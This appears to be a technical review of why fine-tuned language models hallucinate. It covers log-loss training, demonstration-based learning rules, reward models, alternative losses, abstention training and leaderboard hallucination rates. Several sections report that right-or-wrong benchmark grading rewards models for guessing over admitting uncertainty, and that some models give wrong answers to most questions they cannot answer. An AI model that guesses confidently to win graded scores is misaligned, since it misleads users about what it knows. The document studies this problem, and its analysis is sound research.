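The experiments involve facts the model never learned, facts it learned during fine-tuning, and facts it already knew. The statistical accounts explain errors on the first kind. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, accuracy on these facts never exceeded 3.2%, whatever the model was trained on. A model trained only on highly known facts also made these errors, so training on unknown facts did not create them. The model had seen no demonstration of declining to answer, so it answered every question. Matching the demonstrations to the model's knowledge, as Schulman recommended, therefore doesn't stop it from guessing unless some demonstrations also express uncertainty.

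Kaplan and colleagues found that training only on safe facts reduced accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16% to below 5%, while training that included new facts left it near 14%. We would expect this drop from the coverage account. Weakly known facts are those that the pretrained model produces only when it samples, so they are easy to lose as the model becomes more confident.

For the new facts in the demonstrations, maximum likelihood did what its guarantees promise. With enough passes, the model learned about 95% of them.

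The loss of old facts needs a further explanation. Pretraining text presumably mentions the highly known facts many times, so a calibrated model should not get them wrong. The damage also grows with the number of correct demonstrations, whereas every bound for maximum likelihood shrinks. Interference between similar names explains much of the damage, but it does not easily explain why the damage spreads from questions about places to questions about founders, whose subjects have little in common. Ghosal and colleagues and Dang and colleagues describe a loss of attention to names, which fits that spread better. The effect on unrelated kinds of question was less than half as large, so both causes may contribute.

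Log loss causes this forgetting only because developers apply it in two stages, first to the pretraining text and then to the demonstrations. If the model trained on both together, it would be penalized for every old fact it got wrong, but fine-tuning on the demonstrations alone omits that penalty. Self-distillation partly replaces it by using the earlier model's outputs as additional demonstrations. Some of those outputs are wrong, so the method also tends to preserve factual errors the model learned in pretraining.

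## Can another learning rule answer correctly from the same demonstrations?

Log loss does not depend on which other answers the remaining candidate rules would accept. Joshi and colleagues construct learners that use this information. The learners are given a finite reward class R that contains the true rule, but nothing about the demonstrator's habits.

In the simplest version, the demonstrator is always correct and prompts arrive one at a time. The learner answers each prompt and then receives the demonstrator's answer, but gets no feedback on whether its own answer was correct. If it answers "3" to "Name a prime number below 6" and the demonstrator answers "2", both are correct, but the demonstration alone may not show that "3" is.

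### Majority vote

The first learner discards every rule that rejects a demonstrated answer. On a new prompt, it gives the answer that the most remaining rules accept. If some answer satisfies all of them, the learner must be right, because the true rule is always among them. If no answer does, the next demonstration must eliminate at least one rule. The learner therefore makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes.

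A learner that chooses the answer most remaining rules accept can make about half as many mistakes as there are rules. Suppose there are 1,000 rules and every prompt has two possible answers, A and B. On each prompt, only the true rule rejects A, while two false rules reject B, a different two each time. On the first prompt, 999 rules accept A and 998 accept B, so the learner wrongly answers A. The demonstrator answers B, which eliminates the two rules that reject it. On the second prompt, 997 rules accept A and 996 accept B, so the learner is wrong again. The same thing happens on every prompt until the learner has made 499 mistakes.

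Joshi and colleagues show that this learner can need a number of demonstrations proportional to |R| rather than to its logarithm. Even a reward model with a single 32-bit parameter allows about 4.3 billion rules, so the guarantee is useless for a neural network.

### Doubling the weight of some rules

The second learner gives every rule a weight, which starts at 1. It chooses the answer for which the accepting rules have the largest total weight. After each demonstration, it updates the weight of every rule:

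- to zero, if the rule rejects the demonstrated answer;
- to twice its value, if the rule accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own;
- not at all, if the rule accepts both.

The learner does not know whether its answer was wrong, but if it was, the true rule is one of those whose weight doubles.

In the example with 1,000 rules, this learner also gets the first prompt wrong, and the true rule's weight rises to 2. On the second prompt, A and B each have a total weight of 997. If the learner picks the wrong answer in this tie, it makes a second mistake and the true rule's weight rises to 4. B then leads on every later prompt, so the learner makes at most two mistakes instead of 499.

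In general, it makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. The proof has three steps:

1. The total weight never increases. Let G be the weight of the rules that accept only the demonstrated answer, and L the weight of those that accept only the learner's answer. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so L is at least G. The update adds G and removes at least L.
2. The true rule accepts every demonstration, so the learner never discards it. Its weight doubles with each mistake, and is at least 2ᴹ after M mistakes.
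3. The true rule's weight cannot exceed the total, which started at |R|. So 2ᴹ ≤ |R|, and M ≤ log₂|R|.

With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, regardless of how many prompts it sees or how many answers are correct.

This learner makes no mistakes in either example where maximum likelihood failed, even before the first demonstration. In one, the strict and lenient rules both accept 0, but only the lenient rule accepts 1, so the learner answers 0 to every prompt, including those that no demonstration covers. In the other, which has twenty answers, S has a weight of 2 and every other answer has a weight of 1, so the learner answers S. Majority vote would do equally well here, because the doubling matters only when the remaining rules have no answer in common.

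### Guarantees for new prompts

To turn this into a guarantee about new prompts, Joshi and colleagues run the learner once through the m demonstrations and keep its m versions. For each new prompt, they pick one version at random and use its answer. They also soften the update to handle a demonstrator who makes mistakes. Under right-or-wrong grading, the softer update multiplies a rule's weight by 1 − γ if the rule rejects the demonstrated answer and by 1 + γ if it rejects the learner's, where γ is between 0 and 1.

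If the demonstrator is always correct and γ is one half, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's error rate is at most

(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ))/m.

For a million rules, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this is 2.7%. The corresponding figure for maximum likelihood was about 1%, but for a class of a million policies, and a single rule can be compatible with infinitely many policies. The new guarantee also holds if the demonstrator changes habits partway through or chooses each answer based on earlier ones.

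For an imperfect demonstrator, let Δ be an upper limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible value. With a suitable choice of γ, the bound is

V(π̃) − V(π̂) ≤ 2√(6Δ(8 log|R| + 6 log(2/δ))/m) + (16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ))/m.

With the same numbers as before, the bound is 8.3 points if the demonstrator is within one percentage point of the best value. Without any assumption about the demonstrator, Δ is 1 and the bound is 59 points, which is nearly useless. Reducing that bound to 10 points takes about 324,000 demonstrations.

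Syed and Schapire (2007) introduced the basic method earlier, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. An apprentice watches an expert act in an environment with an unknown reward, which they assumed is a weighted combination of known features. They treated learning as a repeated game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an imaginary opponent chooses the reward under which that policy compares worst with the expert. The opponent uses the multiplicative-weights algorithm, which raises or lowers weights by multiplying them by factors, as the learner above does.

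Joshi and colleagues believe this older method can be adapted to their setting by treating each candidate rule as a feature. It would then need on the order of log|R|/ε² demonstrations to come within ε of the demonstrator's value. Their own method needs only on the order of log|R|/ε when the demonstrator is always correct, and it processes each demonstration once. The older method goes through the data many times because it estimates the current policy's value under every rule before each update.

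Syed and Schapire also show that the apprentice may perform substantially better than the expert. This can happen when the expert sometimes gives an answer that fails every candidate rule, because the apprentice has no reason to copy it.

### Neither copying the demonstrator nor finding the true rule

The weighted learner isn't designed to imitate the demonstrator. If every answer to every question is correct, it scores perfectly from the start, even though its answers may have nothing in common with the demonstrator's. Each of its versions gives a single answer to each prompt, so its log loss can be infinite.

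This learner does not identify the true rule either. The strict and lenient rules always keep equal weights, and a false rule can even gain more weight than the true one. Suppose the true rule accepts A and B on some prompt and a false rule accepts only B. If the learner answers A and the demonstrator answers B, the false rule's weight doubles and the true rule's stays the same. A large weight means the learner would have made many mistakes if that rule were true, so the learner should now give that rule more priority. Joshi and colleagues call this reward hedging. The mistake bound holds for every rule that fits the demonstrations, including the true one.

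Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, infers a reward that explains the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy on it. The inferred reward can be badly wrong when the demonstrators are imperfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) reports an experiment on arithmetic problems that require a chain of calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". The experiment used a standard method called maximum entropy to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model on pooled data from imperfect demonstrators. The resulting reward ranked a perfect response above one with at most one error only 32.3% of the time. A reward that scored every response the same would have achieved 50%.

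### Giving several answers

A learner needs fewer demonstrations if it can give k answers and only one has to be correct, as in pass@k. Joshi and colleagues adapt the weighted learner to choose k different answers rather than sample the same policy k times. It chooses the first answer as before. For each later answer, it considers only the rules that reject all the answers chosen so far. If a rule accepts the demonstrated answer but none of the learner's k answers, the learner multiplies that rule's weight by k + 1.

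The total weight still never increases, because for each of the k answers, the demonstration eliminates supporting rules that together weigh at least as much as the rules whose weight rises. All k answers are therefore wrong on at most log|R|/log(k + 1) prompts. For a million rules, this limit is 19 prompts with one answer, 6 with nine and 3 with ninety-nine. When the demonstrator is always correct, no learner can improve on this dependence on k by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

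Chakraborty and Ma find that giving two answers instead of one helps more when the demonstrator makes mistakes. The number of demonstrations needed to come within ε of the demonstrator's value can grow as 1/ε² for a learner that gives one answer, but only as 1/ε for a learner that gives two.

The paper's example has one prompt and two answers, a and b, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε. If ε is 1%, the demonstrator is right 52% of the time, while a learner that guesses is right 50% of the time. To come within one percentage point of the demonstrator, a learner that gives one answer must identify which answer the demonstrator gives slightly more often. Doing so with 95% confidence takes about 1,700 demonstrations, and halving ε quadruples that number. A learner that gives both answers always includes the correct one and needs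 no demonstrations.

More generally, their learner falls short of the demonstrator by at most

3 log|R|/(m log k) + (3 log(1/δ) + 1)/m,

with probability at least 1 − δ, however bad the demonstrator is. For a million rules, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.7 percentage points with two answers and 0.25 with sixteen. The comparison favours the learner, because it sets the best of the learner's k answers against a single answer from the demonstrator. It is also of little use to someone who cannot tell which of two answers is right.

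Sometimes one policy has to do as well as the demonstrator under every rule in R at once, for example because different users apply different standards. Chakraborty and Ma prove that the benefit of a second answer remains then. But when ε is much smaller than 1/k, the learner can need a number of demonstrations proportional to log|R|, no matter how many answers it gives.

### What full answer sets and checkers add

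These guarantees assume the reward class is finite. Pour and colleagues extend the online results to infinite classes, which Joshi and colleagues had left as an open question. For any class, they determine exactly how many mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. If this number is d, on the order of (d + log(1/(εδ)))/ε demonstrations are enough for an error rate of ε. The number is zero exactly when every prompt has an answer that is correct under every reward in the class, so even an infinite class can require no demonstrations.

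They also compare demonstrations with more informative feedback. The difference is greatest when no rule in the class is exactly right, as in the earlier example with three possible answers and three rules that each accept a different pair. They compare the learner's mistakes with the number of prompts on which the best rule's set of correct answers is not exactly right:

| What the learner sees after each answer | Expected extra mistakes over T prompts |
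|---|---|
| One correct answer | At least T/9 in the worst case |
| One correct answer, and whether its own answer was correct | At most of order √(T log T) |
| All the correct answers | At most 1.6 |

Across 9,000 prompts, a learner that sees only demonstrations can make 1,000 extra mistakes in expectation, while one that sees all the correct answers can keep the expected number to 1.6 or fewer.

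In their own guarantee for such cases, Joshi and colleagues instead judge the learner by the rule that accepts the most demonstrated answers. Pour and colleagues object that this rule may also accept many wrong answers, so a learner can do well by this measure and still answer badly.

Hanneke and colleagues show that the gap can be just as serious when the class contains the true rule. In the earlier example, either 1 is correct on every prompt or both 2 and 3 are, and the learner cannot tell which from a demonstrator who never answers 1. With a checker, the learner could submit the answer 1 to a single prompt, then answer 1 to every later prompt if it was correct and 2 if it was not.

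Even when demonstrations are enough to learn a class, they can require many more examples than full answer sets or checker verdicts. The number of demonstrations needed can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, as described earlier, where ℓ is the largest number of correct answers per prompt. With full answer sets or checker verdicts, the number needed for the same class grows only roughly as 1/ε. With three correct answers per prompt and an error rate ε of 1%, learning from demonstrations could take around 10,000 times as many examples, ignoring constants.

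This result doesn't contradict the finite-class guarantee, in which the number of demonstrations grows as log|R|/ε, because the hard classes are infinite. For a finite class to be equally hard to learn to an error rate of ε, log|R| would have to be at least of order 1/ε^(ℓ−1). The result is a reason to value program tests and proof checkers, but it isn't evidence that demonstrations are this inefficient for real tasks, because other classes of the same complexity need far fewer.

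### The cost of tracking every rule

The weighted learner needs few demonstrations but far too much computation. It must store and update a weight for every rule, so its running time and memory grow in proportion to |R|. Each additional 32-bit parameter in a reward model multiplies |R| by about 4.3 billion. The learner must also search all possible texts for the one with the greatest total weight.

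Joshi and colleagues hope that a simplified version will be practical. Their method, like Syed and Schapire's, alternates between finding a reward that separates the demonstrator's answers from the current policy's and choosing a policy that does well on that reward. Neural networks could approximate both steps, but developers would first have to choose a reward class, because pretraining does not supply one.

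That choice matters, as a result about an existing method called SPIN shows. SPIN trains a model to prefer the demonstrations to its own samples, which resembles the first of the two steps. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that, for one variant of SPIN, the average update is identical to that of ordinary log loss. The variant uses the model's own log-probabilities as the reward. Its update differs from the log-loss update by a term that averages the gradient of log π over the model's samples. That average is

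Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. So the variant uses extra computation to draw samples and, on average, gains nothing from them.

### Why reinforcement learning improves on likelihood

Developers already train language models on learned rewards, often by collecting pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, fitting a reward model to these preferences, and then using reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score. Swamy and colleagues ask why this usually works better than fitting the language model to the preferences directly by maximum likelihood. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from, and sampling from the language model adds none. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same policy under idealised conditions, most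 importantly that the reward class and the policy class match.

Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes by training Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarise text. Both routes used the same starting model, preference data and optimiser. In the first, the model learned directly from the preferences. In the second, it wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the language model learned to prefer the best to the worst. GPT-4o, acting as judge, favoured the second route by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap was about the same for different amounts of preference data.

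They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Two networks of the same size have the same number of possible settings, but training may need fewer examples to find a simple function than a complicated one. If the right reward is simple, the reward model will learn it quickly, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas direct training has to search among all policies. They compare this to learning a maze, where a reward only has to distinguish routes that reach the exit from those that do not, while a policy has to specify the right direction at every junction.

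Several results support this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the language model chose among summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging them is indeed easier. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second route barely improved the results, so the benefit does not seem to come simply from having more samples. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would disappear when judging was as hard as writing. They tested this in two ways:

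- With summaries of only two words, the second route's advantage fell to about one percentage point at most.
- With a reward that counted how many words matched a human-written summary in order, the advantage vanished. To compute this reward, a judge must know the human summary, and could then simply copy it.

The predictions came true, but the tests covered only one kind of task and small models. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for any method to improve.

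The results suggest that a transformer that scores answers can be easier to learn than one that writes them, even when both have the same number of settings. But Swamy and colleagues' reward model learned from pairs that included worse answers, which correct demonstrations don't provide. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a reward model trained on demonstrations alone would bring the same benefit.

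### Replacements for log loss

Other researchers keep the demonstrations and the ordinary training procedure but change the loss. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) describes a family of losses in which the loss on each token is a function f(p) of the probability p that the model gives that token. Log loss is −log p. A common alternative is −p. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes this alternative as recently popularised and tests it alongside log loss on long reasoning texts. The motivation is that log loss sometimes overfits when the answers are long.

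The losses differ most on tokens that the model finds unlikely. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the model's score for the demonstrated token, before the scores are converted to probabilities:

| Probability of the demonstrated token | −log p | −p | −p¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
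| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 |

Log loss pushes hardest on the tokens that surprise the model most, while −p almost ignores them.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared such losses on 8 base models and 27 benchmarks. Losses that give little weight to unlikely tokens, such as −p and −p¹⁰, consistently beat log loss when the model was already strong in the task's area. Log loss was better when the model was weak, and no loss was best in between. The paper's explanation is that log loss suits training from scratch, but a pretrained model's predictions are already useful and long demonstrations contain noise. A token to which a strong model assigns very low probability may therefore be an error or a quirk of the demonstrator, while for a weak model it is more likely to be something the model needs to learn.

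*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead reduces the influence of demonstrations that the model has already mastered, arguing that they add noise and slow learning on the others. This is nearly the opposite of −p, which reduces the influence of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes log loss as training towards a target that gives the demonstrated token a probability of 1 and every other token a probability of 0. Self-distillation, which protected old facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, can be seen as softening this target.

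Some of these losses do not train the model to match the distribution of demonstrated answers. In the prime-number example, where six people answered 2, three answered 3 and one answered 5, the loss −p is lowest when the model always answers 2. The model is then always right, but it never answers 3 or 5, which are also correct, so its coverage is worse than with log loss.

But −p does not solve the problems Joshi and colleagues identified. Like log loss, it has no term for prompts without demonstrations, so it can't distinguish a policy that answers them correctly from one that answers 1 under the strict rule. In the example with twenty answers, the rival's policy gives S a probability of 1/10 and the true rule's policy gives it 1/11, so any loss that falls as the probability of the demonstrated answer rises will select the rival.

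Summing −p over tokens also favors the less accurate policy in Rohatgi and colleagues' example with 1,000-token answers, where log loss is lower for a policy that is wrong on 14% of prompts than for one that is wrong on 0.1%. With the summed loss, the accurate policy's average is 0.50 above the minimum and the inaccurate policy's is 0.14 above it. If p is instead the probability of the whole answer, minimizing −p would select the accurate policy. However, the gradient of that loss is proportional to the answer's probability, so a long answer that starts with a very low probability would have almost no effect on training.

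## Does training a model to say "I don't know" remove the errors?

If no demonstration declines to answer, the model learns to answer every prompt, whatever loss the developer uses. Always saying "I don't know" would remove its errors but also its correct answers, so the model has to learn when to abstain. Demonstrations can teach this only if the abstentions are on questions the model can't answer, and reinforcement learning can teach it only if the reward makes abstaining better than guessing on those questions.

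### Copying the demonstrator's abstentions

A calibrated model says "I don't know" as often as the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator answers 80% of a certain kind of question, a model that knows none of the answers will guess on about 80% of them.

As Schulman pointed out, these abstentions also reflect what the demonstrator knows, not what the model knows. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the demonstrator and the model can both answer 50, only the demonstrator can answer another 20, only the model can answer a further 20, and neither can answer the last 10. If the model's guesses are always wrong, the results are:

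| Model's behaviour | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Abstains when the demonstrator would | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Abstains when it lacks the answer | 70 | 0 | 30 |

The last two models abstain equally often, but the one that copies the demonstrator makes 20 errors and withholds 20 correct answers.

To avoid this mismatch, a developer could ask the pretrained model each question several times and replace the demonstrated answer with "I don't know" whenever the model fails. This also removes the pressure to guess that comes from calibration. The lower bound for calibrated models counts only the unseen prompts that the source would answer, and relabelling removes the prompts the model fails from that count.

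The model must still identify which new questions it can't answer. Suppose it abstains on 27 of the 30 questions it can't answer, but also on 7 of the 70 it can. Abstaining reduces its wrong answers from 30 to 3, but also reduces its correct answers from 70 to 63. Relabelling is also unlikely to help when a model is confidently wrong, as in Hu and colleagues' questions about similar scientists.

Abstaining also reduces coverage. In the example with twenty answers, a user who can check answers needed up to 29 samples to find the correct one with 95% confidence. If the model learns to abstain nine times in ten and otherwise answers as before, that user needs 299 samples for the same confidence and gains nothing from the abstentions.

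### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Joshi and colleagues' exam marking scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. Giving "I don't know" full marks would not work either, because every candidate rule would then accept it and a learner could get a perfect score by always abstaining, without any demonstrations.

Kalai and colleagues prove that if abstentions score zero, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. They consider a question with finitely many plausible responses, each of which scores either 1 or 0. The model doesn't know which responses are correct, but it has some probability for each. The proof is short:

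1. At least one response other than an abstention is correct, so the probabilities that each such response is correct add up to at least 1.
2. At least one of them must therefore have a positive probability of being correct.
3. Giving that response has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores exactly zero.

The result also applies to models that can search the web, because a guess still has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing useful.

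The proof doesn't depend on how large the benefit of guessing is. Random guessing gains an average of 25 points on 100 multiple-choice questions with four options, but only about 0.27 points on 100 questions about unknown birthdays, which a developer comparing two models could easily miss. Right-or-wrong grading therefore creates a strong incentive to guess when guesses often succeed, but a weak one when the facts are very obscure.

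Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They took the benchmarks from two curated leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added two widely used tests, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The nine cover multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics, and software repairs that must pass a set of tests.

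The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Even there, an abstention may score lower than a partly invented answer, because the grading instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes accept wrong answers.

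Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more tests for hallucination will not be enough. A model that guesses when it is unsure will score higher on most of the tests developers use to compare models than an otherwise identical model that always abstains when unsure, so a few specialised tests that favour abstaining may have little influence.

The survey is small and covers only prominent leaderboards. It leaves out HELM's separate safety leaderboard, for example, which includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer. More importantly, the survey shows how benchmarks score answers, but not how much those scores affect training. A developer can reward abstention during training even if public leaderboards don't, although the resulting model may rank lower on them.

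### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If an answer has probability q of being correct, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

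This is positive only if q is greater than t, so the model should answer exactly when its confidence exceeds the target. Giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, because subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the original scheme.

| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be correct |
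|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The first version of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which corresponds to a target of two thirds.

Kalai and colleagues note that several Indian national exams, the American Mathematics Competitions and earlier versions of the SAT already work this way. Many earlier tests for hallucination also penalised errors, but most did not state the size of the penalty. A larger penalty favours models that abstain more often, so when the penalty is hidden, no model can do best at every penalty unless it is always right. If the instructions state the confidence target, one model can adjust how often it abstains and do best at every target.

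Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. Testers can check for it by asking the same questions at different confidence targets and comparing the rates of correct and wrong answers. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure can be behaviourally calibrated but still badly calibrated in the sense used in their lower bound.

The same scores could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. If the model answers a question with probability g, and its answers are correct with probability q, its expected reward is g(q − t)/(1 − t). The best g is 1 if q is above t and 0 if q is below t. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model to either always answer or always abstain on each question, whereas log loss pushes it to copy the demonstrator's mixture of answering and abstaining.

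These rewards limit errors but do not remove them. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly but cannot tell which 60. With a target of 0.5, its best choice is to answer them all, which produces 40 errors. With a target of 0.75, it should abstain on them all, which gives up 60 correct answers. In general, with a target of t, abstaining on such a group is better only if more than a fraction 1 − t of the answers would be wrong. A higher target reduces errors, but the model then answers fewer questions unless it gets better at recognizing which of its answers are correct.

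The 2025 paper argues for confidence targets on theoretical grounds and does not train a model with them. It also leaves open whether existing models are behaviourally calibrated.

### Objections to confidence targets

Penalties for wrong answers may discourage useful attempts. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, agrees that grading without penalties encourages hallucination, but notes that an attempt can be useful even if it might not work, for example when programming a new feature. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding confidence targets to SWE-bench, which tests programming. A target of zero is the same as ordinary right-or-wrong grading, so a developer could answer the objection by choosing a low target when a failed attempt would do little harm, and a high one when nobody will check the result.

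Choosing the target is harder for general use, because the harm from an error depends on the question and the user. Kalai and colleagues consider these harms impractical to estimate, and argue that even an arbitrary target allows fair grading if the instructions state it. That works for a benchmark, but chatbot users rarely state a target. A model could learn to abstain when the instructions mention a penalty and still guess when they don't.

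The scoring also allows only three outcomes. A person who is unsure of a date might say "sometime in autumn", or leave the date out of a longer answer. The scoring would count a biography with fifty correct facts and one false one as an error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but consider three outcomes better than two.

### How often current models guess

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. Its 6,000 short questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models answer from memory, without web access. They are told that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but not what the penalty is.

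The main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so each wrong answer carries a one-point penalty, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to half a point, which would lower the target to one third.

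They define the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer fully correctly, not among all its answers. In the first round, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of questions correctly, so a test of accuracy alone would have ranked them equal, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Applied to the other 61% of questions, those rates mean that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly and Grok 4 about 39%.

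In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the questions that had become too easy and reduced the total to 3,000. The following rates are from the new version. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers:

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
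| LFM3-1.7B | Not stated | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

All the figures come from Artificial Analysis. Those for the two OpenAI models are from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort are from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the others are from the current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

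A model can have a high hallucination rate but make few errors. On the same leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The 12-point difference means it answered about 12% of questions incorrectly, which leaves about 9% for abstentions and partly correct answers. Incorrect answers therefore make up about 57% of the questions it didn't get fully right, a hallucination rate close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

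The rate can also change when the number of errors does not, as in this example with 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Abstains on 20 questions it used to get right | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Learns 15 answers it used to lack | 75 | 20 | 5 | 80% |

The second model has the lowest rate but is the least useful, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly. A small model such as LFM3-1.7B can have a low rate because it often abstains. Gemini 4 Carbon's low rate probably has a different explanation, since the model ranked first on the benchmark when Google released it in October.

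Comparisons between successive models suggest that developers can reduce guessing without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Wrong answers must therefore have fallen by at least 45%. These figures come from the older set of questions, so they can't be compared with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of abstention training, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

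Hallucination rates do not always fall. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) reports that Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, but its hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%.

That index now gives some credit for abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 40. Guessing on one of those 40 raises its index score by 0.1 points if the guess is correct and lowers it by 0.125 if it is wrong, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 56% likely to be correct. For a model that answers 80 correctly and abstains on the rest, the threshold is 71%. Kalai and colleagues called for this kind of change to mainstream rankings, but it affects only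 a small part of the index, and the models are not told the threshold.

Under the same instructions, some leading models gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions they did not answer correctly, while others did so for about one in twenty-five. This range is evidence that language models need not guess whenever they lack an answer. It is consistent with the lower bounds, because a model that has learned to abstain need not be calibrated to its data source.

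The range does not show that errors can be eliminated. The lowest rate on the leaderboard is 4%, even though the questions are short and factual and the instructions encourage abstention. The rates also do not measure wrong answers in long proofs or programs, where a model may be unable to identify which step is wrong.
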